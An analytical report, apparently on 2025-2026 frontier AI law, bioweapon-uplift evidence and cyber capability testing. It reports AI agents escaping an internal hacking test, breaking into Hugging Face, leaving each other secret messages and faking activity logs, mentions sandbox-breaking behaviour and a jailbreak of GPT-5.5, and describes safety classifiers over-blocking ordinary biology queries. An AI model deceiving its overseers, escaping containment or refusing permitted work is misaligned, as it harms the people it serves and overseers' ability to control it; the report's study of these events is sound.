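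Technology companies lobbied Hochul for months, and she proposed replacing nearly the whole bill with California's text. Legislators resisted and kept the 72-hour deadline, the dedicated office and the requirement for detail, but they gave up the ban on unreasonably risky models and accepted much lower fines. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the result, although a campaign fund backed by OpenAI's president set out to defeat the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores.

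Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* suggests that the closer match with California could make compliance easier for companies that operate in several states. That is a fair reason to share definitions and forms but a weak one for dropping the ban, because obeying the ban in New York would not have broken any rule in California.

### The first alleged breach

SB 53 probably changed little about which companies had safety frameworks, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had all published one before it passed. But a company can now be fined for breaking its framework.

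SB 53 faced its first public test within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first to reach the High level for cyberattack capability. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a watchdog group called the Midas Project then alleged that the release violated the law. OpenAI's framework calls for extra safeguards on such models to stop them from deceiving the company, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place.

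OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that this model did not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said the new model's system card had clarified it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity.

The timing is the weakest part of OpenAI's defence, because a safety rule does little to constrain a company that can decide what the rule means on the day of the release. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether the model lacked autonomy, since OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test and relied on proxies. Good faith would probably protect the company against a charge of making misleading statements, but SB 53 treats failure to follow a framework as a separate violation, which the good-faith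 exemption does not cover. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

Even so, the complaint counts in the law's favour, because a small group with no inside access was able to allege a breach that carries a fine by comparing two public documents.

### The hack that OpenAI did not have to report

The rules on reporting incidents have worked less well. In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped from an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that this "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar escapes, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says none of them triggered the law. The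 public learned of the OpenAI case because Hugging Face announced the attack and OpenAI came forward five days later.

The reason is in the definitions. Nobody was hurt, and there is no sign that the damage came near $1 billion. The deception category fits best, because the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, so one could argue that the agents' deception of OpenAI fell outside the test. But the state would also have had to find a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which has no defined measure.

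Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. However, a report in July would have given the state little information that was not soon in the news. An earlier report could have helped more, since OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The legal researchers Arnold and Llerena argue that the case shows the need for better information-sharing requirements. To be useful, such requirements would have to cover near misses as well as injuries, as aviation reporting does.

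Officials in states without a frontier AI law responded more forcefully. Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI in a letter of 3 August that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They asked it to preserve its records and to stop testing advanced hacking until it could show that the testing was safe. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, also announced an investigation. These actions give some support to the opponents of SB 1047 who thought existing law was enough, although the attorneys general acted only after the break-in.

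Later that month OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had once opposed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter cybersecurity requirements. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared specialises in AI control systems, warned that the cost could become a "moat" protecting established companies, but said the measures might be necessary anyway. The $500 million threshold would spare small companies most of that cost.

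### What disclosure can verify

Outsiders can check whether a company has published a framework and whether its public statements are consistent with it, but they cannot tell from a system card whether the tests took place as described or whether better elicitation would have produced a more alarming result. The Attorney General can sue over a false statement but needs some reason to suspect one, which is most likely to come from an employee. California's whistleblower protection is narrow and New York's Act has none, so these weaknesses are more serious than they look.

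The laws also give nobody a way to challenge the standard itself. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, summed up SB 53's requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A company can weaken its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons on time. Anthropic made the kind of change the law allows when it withdrew its promise to pause training about a month after SB 53 took effect.

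This gives developers an incentive to promise "appropriate" testing rather than a particular test before every release, because they could be caught skipping the particular test but could hardly break the vaguer promise. New York's requirement of detail should reduce this incentive a little. The fines will do little to counter it, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

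Brookings, a Washington think tank, says California's strategy is to start with structured transparency and build the evidence for later regulation. Lawmakers need to receive that evidence, but OpenAI had no duty to report the best-known incident of SB 53's first year. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles of AI governance, such as safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague agreement.

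### Bringing in auditors

Illinois became the first state to require annual outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Act otherwise closely resembles the California and New York laws. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, the audits begin a year later, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

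*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass every year. An auditor with access to internal records could still establish whether a test took place or a safeguard was switched on, which readers of a system card cannot do. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, an auditor could have examined OpenAI's evidence about autonomy, but would still have had to decide what an ambiguous sentence meant.

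According to the NYU center, New York first passed a similar audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations. Technology companies also lobbied fiercely against the Illinois bill, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not. Anthropic did have concerns about the details. Rewind 93.5, a local radio station, reports that legislators addressed these, and concerns from Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency, by clarifying who could act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect confidential information.

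California has taken a different route, writing rules for auditors without requiring developers to hire any. Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors the agency recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. A developer may pay its auditor at market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and the auditor must be free of the developer's control. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the system voluntary. A developer's main legal reason to use it is that a court can consider the audit if someone sues over harm from the developer's model, though the audit does not settle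 the case.

Bauer-Kahan's companion bill requires the agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of compliance with state law. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft also barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. Dropping that rule was a mistake, because the hope of a job soon after an audit can influence an auditor nearly as much as an offer during it.

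Illinois's audits will begin on the day California's criteria are due, a year before the register has to open. The first compulsory audits may therefore happen before California has recognised any verification organisations. But if California later decides to require audits, much of the system needed for them will already exist.

### The federal order against state laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. It directed the Justice Department to challenge in court state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Under the order, states whose AI laws the government considered onerous could also lose some federal broadband money. The department announced a task force to bring these lawsuits on 9 January 2026.

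An executive order cannot repeal a state law. To override one, the federal government has to win in court, or Congress has to pass a statute that displaces the state rules, as some federal bills would. One possible argument in court is that the states are compelling companies to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. This argument particularly threatens disclosure laws, because they mostly require companies to publish documents.

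Another argument is that a patchwork of state rules burdens interstate commerce. Levi and colleagues at Skadden see a patchwork emerging, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common model taking shape. The second description fits better so far, since the three states' laws share core definitions and thresholds and differ mainly in deadlines, audits and fines.

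New York finished its amendments and Illinois passed its law despite the order. The California and New York statutes also allow the states to accept incident reports made under a federal rule that is at least as strict, although New York still requires a copy.

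## Claims that models could help make biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than its earlier models had, because it could not rule out that Opus 4 would help a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT Agent two months later. Neither company claimed to have shown that its model was dangerous, so their claims are hard for a regulator to act on and for anyone to disprove.

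### Two precautionary decisions

Anthropic then sorted its protections into numbered safety levels. The third level, ASL-3, aims to make a model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and its weights harder to steal. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing these measures while its newest model still did not need them. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the worry was that a "novice terrorist" could make a far more destructive weapon with the model's help. He said the company was not "claiming affirmatively" that the model was risky, and Anthropic kept the option of relaxing the protections if later tests cleared the model.

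In June 2025, OpenAI said it expected its coming models to reach its High threshold in biology (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*). In July it applied the High label to ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and run code for its user. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI nevertheless trained the model to refuse suspicious requests, sent some requests to experts for review, and monitored use. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the company for acting without waiting for proof.

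### Where the thresholds lie

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines the two thresholds the company now uses for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. Such a model increases the number of people who might attempt an attack. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team developing a *new* weapon could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. This could make the worst possible attack worse.

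The summary of the September 2026 card states that Mythos 5.1 "has CB-1 capabilities", meaning that it passes the lower threshold. Later in the card, Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that any model passes this threshold, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as if they did. Someone who reads only the summary will not learn that the classification is a precaution.

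Later that month Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, according to its *System Card* (2026) for that model. Anthropic releases its largest models in two versions, Mythos for vetted users and Fable, with stricter safeguards, for everyone else. When it released Mythos 5 in June, it judged that the model fell short of CB-2 but said this was much less clear than for earlier models (Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5). It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

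### What question sets and experts can show

Question sets are the least expensive kind of evidence and the easiest to repeat. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, human experts averaged 0.22 out of 1 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. This score shows that the model can answer questions many virologists can't, but it cannot show whether an untrained person could use the information. Small differences between models' scores mean little, since Opus 5 and Mythos 5 swapped places when Anthropic updated how it ran the test.

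In longer automated tests, a model has to plan or design something in many steps. For one of these, Anthropic and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics used unpublished data on RNA so that no model could have memorised the answers. Mythos 5.1 on average beat at least three-quarters of the 57 skilled people who had tried the same task. Anthropic considers such results necessary but not sufficient evidence for its decision. It plans to stop using a test of whether a model can design DNA that gets past suppliers' security checks, because it doubts that a high score means the design would work.

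In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge its responses. Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, indicating that it saved an expert meaningful time. Two of three chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the score for a world-leading expert. The reviewers also found guesses presented as figures, errors of a factor of ten or more, and plans that were too optimistic until someone challenged them. Experts can find mistakes that a set of test questions would not reveal, but a panel this small cannot measure the model's ability precisely.

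Another of Anthropic's exercises is harder to reconcile with its conclusion about CB-2. Two specialists in plant disease and three general microbiologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. This suggests that the model can make up for much of a gap in expertise, which is what CB-2 is about. But every team had the model, so the exercise could not measure how much the model contributed, and planning to protect a crop is very different from making a working weapon.

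The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of similar exercises with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of CB-2, but he asked what result would have crossed the threshold and doubted that the method would reveal a sudden jump in capability in advance. Anthropic explains its decision by listing the weaknesses it considers disqualifying, such as a lack of original ideas and poor strategic judgement, but outsiders cannot tell from this list how far a model would have to improve.

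### A trial in a real laboratory

A randomised trial measures uplift more directly, by comparing people who have a model with similar people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone had first taken a four-hour course in using language models.

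The five tasks together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a virus (a harmless one common in gene therapy) and measure RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

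Hong and colleagues decided beforehand that the main outcome would be completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The table shows the results for this outcome and the most important secondary ones.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
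| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| Estimated effect on a typical task | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

The first line is a null result, but the data are consistent with anything from the models cutting success by three-quarters to more than doubling it. P is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large in the models' favour if they had no effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. The cell-growing result is just above that threshold for all participants and below it for the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions. The group with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

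The last line comes from a statistical model that pools all five tasks. Under that model, the probability that AI helped is about 86%, but the researchers built it after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people get started and get further, but not to have helped more of them finish.

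Participants' use of the models suggests some reasons. The models often gave them the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. Heavier users did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for work that depends on handling cells and recognising when they look unhealthy.

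The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect on tasks this hard. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. The researchers had registered the main outcome in advance and kept control of the design, so the Forum's involvement is a weak reason to distrust the result.

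Developers also run trials. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model better known for its hacking ability, includes two uplift trials from 2026, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic scenario (Anthropic).

### Exaggerated, or out of date?

Hong's result can be read as evidence that the companies exaggerated. The trial supports this reading more than its age might suggest, because participants could use Claude Opus 4 without its classifiers. Anthropic had introduced ASL-3 for that model a month earlier. The control group had internet access without AI tools, which is also close to the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's definition of High. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that AI would raise success on the core tasks from 12% to 27%, but no such increase appeared.

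The companies had said only that they could not rule out meaningful help, not that success would double. The trial does not rule out meaningful help either, because its interval extends to 2.62. Even a small rise in success could matter if many people tried and one success might kill thousands. The result is strong evidence against the stronger claim that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn a novice into a competent virologist. It is also a good reason not to treat a high score on virology questions as proof that a model helps in practice.

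The trial by Hong and colleagues was limited in that it tested older models, novices and a narrow set of tasks. In a September 2026 report on misuse, quoted in The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI*, Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models had been well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that for current models "we cannot make that same assurance". This statement concerns trained scientists, whom Hong and colleagues did not test, so it neither confirms nor refutes the earlier worry about novices.

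Some trained scientists clearly want help from models. The same misuse report describes a request from a military research facility for help altering a mosquito-borne virus, supposedly for civilian purposes. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. These findings show that there is demand for the help and that it is hard to tell who should have it, but not how much difference the model made.

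The limited tasks could bias the trial in either direction. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and made the DNA work easier than usual, so a real project would be harder than their five tasks. But Anthropic's red-teamers found Mythos 5.1 very strong at logistics and choosing a scenario, neither of which the trial measured.

Pointing to newer models is reasonable but can be overused. The trial ran for eight weeks and took another six months to publish, by which time developers had released better models. If the release of better models is always enough to dismiss a null result, no trial can count against the claim. The solution is to repeat the same tasks with current models and more people. By a standard power calculation, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from a 6.6% success rate. Such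 a trial would be large, but it would cost little compared with training a frontier model.

The 2025 precautions probably guarded against a danger that was small at the time. The trial is much weaker evidence about late-2026 models.

### Can a regulator act on "we cannot rule it out"?

If a rule required safeguards only for proven dangers, developers could avoid its burdens by not looking for dangers, as Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out. Requiring safeguards unless a developer can rule out the danger gives it a reason to look. A developer with poor tests could then honestly say that it cannot rule out danger in almost any capable system, which seems to give a regulator reason to ignore the statement, but this flaw is less serious than letting developers benefit from not looking. Developers would also have an incentive to run a weak test and declare the danger ruled out, so the regulator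 would need a say in how tests elicit a model's capabilities.

Such a rule also needs a condition for lifting its requirements. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might relax its protections for Opus 4, but 16 months later it was still treating new and more capable models as having reached the lower threshold. A company may decide for itself that this is prudent, but a regulator that imposes it on everyone should specify what evidence would rule out the danger, such as a trial precise enough to exclude a doubling of novices' success.

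The evidence a regulator should demand depends on what it intends to do. Classifiers, monitoring and protection against theft are fairly cheap, and a developer can loosen them later. If a developer honestly cannot rule out that its model would help someone make a mass-casualty weapon, that seems reason enough to require these safeguards. It is a poor basis for withdrawing a model from everyone, because some doubt will remain about every capable model. Open-weight models are the hardest case, because their safeguards are so easy to remove that a regulator can do little except allow the release or forbid it.

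Disclosure laws already give developers' precautions some legal force. Anthropic uses its CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds in the compliance framework it wrote for California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. If a large developer promises safeguards for models it treats as having reached a threshold and then leaves them out, California's Attorney General can sue without proving that the model was dangerous. But the developer can change the threshold, as Anthropic did for novel weapons in 2026, according to its August risk report.

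### The cost to biologists

Much of the knowledge needed to make a vaccine is also useful for making a weapon, so classifiers that block questions about one will often block questions about the other. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers passed many biology questions to an older, weaker model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz called the range of these questions sometimes "comically" broad and estimated that all of Fable's safeguards together interrupted about 5% of ordinary queries. He defended the arrangement because the practical alternative was not having Fable. That is a good argument for most users but a weaker one for virologists, because the safeguards may interrupt all of their work queries.

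It was also unclear why some models had stricter safeguards than others. In July, Mowshowitz asked in *Claude Opus 5* why Fable needed stricter biology classifiers than Opus 5, which did slightly better on virology tests. Anthropic had explained that Opus 5 was weaker in other ways, such as judging how much work a task required. In September it gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded safeguards as Fable, which made Opus less useful to biologists.

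Fable 5.2, released in November, still blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In early testing it blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than its predecessor, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. If that is right, many of the earlier blocks did not make anyone safer. Opus 5 answers the requests that Fable 5.2 blocks, and organisations can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program for access to Mythos.

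Verified access is probably the best compromise available, because it lets a vaccine laboratory use the strongest model while keeping it from people who haven't been vetted. But it leaves a private company to decide who counts as a legitimate biologist, and a well-known university will find it easier to qualify than a small laboratory abroad. A public register of approved researchers, which every developer could consult, would spare biologists from applying to each company separately. The American programme for dangerous pathogens already registers laboratories in a similar way. Regulators would also need better figures on how much research people delay or give up, because Anthropic's percentages count only blocked requests.

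## Claude Mythos Preview: a claim about cyberattack and how it was tested

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to release it to the public, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company had said only that it could not rule out a danger in biology, but this time it said it had seen the model find and exploit such flaws, and it gave examples that other people could look up.

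### What Anthropic claimed

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the program's developers don't know about and so haven't fixed. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found thousands of serious zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic concluded that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at this work.

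In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) set out the technical evidence. They put the model on an isolated computer with a program and its source code, asked it to find a vulnerability, and left it to work alone. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost less than $20,000. The worst flaw these runs found was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Other runs found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Anthropic says automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it.

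Some of the examples are less alarming than they sound. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit. The model failed to build a working exploit for a flaw in the kind of software that cloud providers use to keep customers' systems separate.

The comparison with an older model is stronger evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, and the next version of Firefox fixed them all. When Carlini and colleagues had Opus 4.6 write exploits for these flaws, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. The exploits worked against the JavaScript component by itself, so an attacker would have needed to do more to take over a computer through the complete browser. In another test, on roughly a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully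 patched programs, while the older models took control of none.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (May 2026) that Anthropic had been most worried that the model could combine flaws into complete attacks as well as find them. The company had not trained it specifically to do so. The skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, and Anderljung and colleagues had warned of this kind of unplanned capability in 2023.

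### What outsiders could verify

More than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched when Anthropic announced them, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Outsiders therefore had to take the figure of "thousands" largely on trust. Anthropic hired security contractors to review reports before it sent them to maintainers, the people who look after each program. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed. Carlini and colleagues estimated that if the remaining reports were as reliable, they had found over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities. But Anthropic sent the contractors the bugs it ranked most severe, so the remaining reports may well be less reliable.

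Anthropic also published hashes of some reports it was keeping secret. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it is practically impossible to write a different document that produces the same code. Anthropic promised to publish these reports within 135 days of telling the affected developer about the flaw. Anyone can then recompute the hash and confirm that the company already had that text in April. This is a good way to hold a company to a claim it cannot yet prove, although readers cannot tell from a hash whether the flaw is serious.

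The patched vulnerabilities are better evidence because the programs are open source, so anyone can read the corrected code. Anthropic reported that maintainers had fixed its three main examples: a flaw in OpenBSD, a flaw in FFmpeg, and a group of flaws in Linux that let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. Stanislav Fort, whose company AISLE has a competing AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, tested other models on some of the same code. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he accepted that results of this kind "are real".

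### Why only selected defenders got the model

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon and wanted to give defenders a head start. It also said it still needed better safeguards to block the model's most dangerous output and would try new ones on a less capable model.

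Carlini and colleagues compared the situation with the arrival of fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input to see what breaks it. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of defence. The researchers expected that AI would also favour defenders eventually, after a transition that might be "tumultuous".

However, the value of a head start depends on how much maintainers can fix in that time, and by April they had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities. Anthropic's human review kept the company from flooding volunteers with bad reports, but it also slowed the fixes. Fort worried that the project would make a critical defence available only through one company's service. A small water company had no access to the model, although it would benefit whenever Microsoft or Linux developers fixed a flaw. Anthropic widened access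 in October by introducing three tiers for security professionals. By then it had released later Mythos models, and the US government had cut off access to one of them in June.

### The British government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models but cannot compel developers to take part, ran its own tests in April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level exercises, in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025.

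Real attacks require many such steps in a row, so AISI had also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely, since a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 65% would fit the result, but even one success shows that the model can take over this network.

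The network was an easy target because it had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, and said it could not tell how the model would do against a well-defended one. Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

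Other models soon caught up. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and achieved a complete takeover in 2 of 10 attempts. These differences are too small to show which model is better. According to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

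AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded even that trend, though The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* says it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

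### Could smaller models find the same flaws?

Fort took code containing vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight found the main flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. The smallest cost 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments by which developers charge). The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one model fully worked it out. Fort concluded that the valuable part of this work is the system built around a model to choose where to look and check the results.

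The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* lists the security expert Bruce Schneier and the commentators Gary Marcus and Cal Newport among those who quoted Fort's test. Fort's test was much easier than the original task, because Anthropic's model had to find a flaw somewhere in a whole program, while Fort's models were given the faulty function and some explanation of what it did. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* likewise said that Fort's models had very little to search.

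The small models also raised many false alarms. After a reader's challenge, Fort gave six of them the corrected FreeBSD code three times each, and they still reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs. Only one of the six was right every time. A model that reports a flaw in most of the code it sees will catch most real flaws, but it will also give maintainers too many false reports to check. Fort published these results and argued that they show why the surrounding system matters. He also said he had not shown that small models could find and exploit the flaw by themselves.

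AISLE's everyday work supports the sceptics better than this experiment does. Fort reports that its system, which uses various companies' models, had found more than 180 externally validated vulnerabilities in over 30 projects since mid-2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*, the security firm Forescout also used widely available models to find four zero-days in a single networking program, one of them in code its researchers had already checked by hand. Its vice-president admitted that these models might not match the scale, speed and quality of Mythos.

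### Was the announcement marketing?

Anthropic stood to gain commercially from the announcement. It advertised a uniquely powerful model to every large company and set the price for use beyond the free credits at $125 per million output tokens, five times that of Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* argued that small open models could reproduce most of the published analyses. The episode also resembled OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019, when critics complained that OpenAI had offered hints without evidence.

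Anthropic offered much more evidence than OpenAI had, and its central claim held up. Maintainers fixed real flaws, a government body watched the model take over a network, and no attempt to reproduce the results with small models came close to matching the jump in writing exploits. The sceptics were right that finding vulnerabilities did not depend on Mythos and that Anthropic's lead was short. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos in AISI's tests within weeks, though Anthropic had predicted that such capabilities would spread.

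It is less certain that the restriction achieved much. Anthropic's worry about safeguards was reasonable. AISI researchers needed six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. If a competitor was going to release a similarly capable model so soon with safeguards like these, withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders only weeks of extra time, though that still helped anyone who patched software during those weeks.

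AISI found in 2026 that DeepSeek's V4-Pro, one of the best open-weight models, matched a closed model released five months earlier on cyber tasks. AISI cautioned that open-weight developers might not reproduce the latest jumps in capability as quickly.

### A harder network, and a mistake in setting it up

AISI then built tougher networks with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that helps organisations defend themselves. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The table compares the two company networks.

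| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Weak | Hardened, with separate corporate, management and research areas |
| Route for an attacker | Planted by the designers | None planted |
| Defensive software | None | Automated protection on each machine |
| People or AI responding to the attack | None | None |
| Starting point | Inside the network | Meant to be outside; inside because of an error |
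| First models to succeed | Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 | GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11; GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 |

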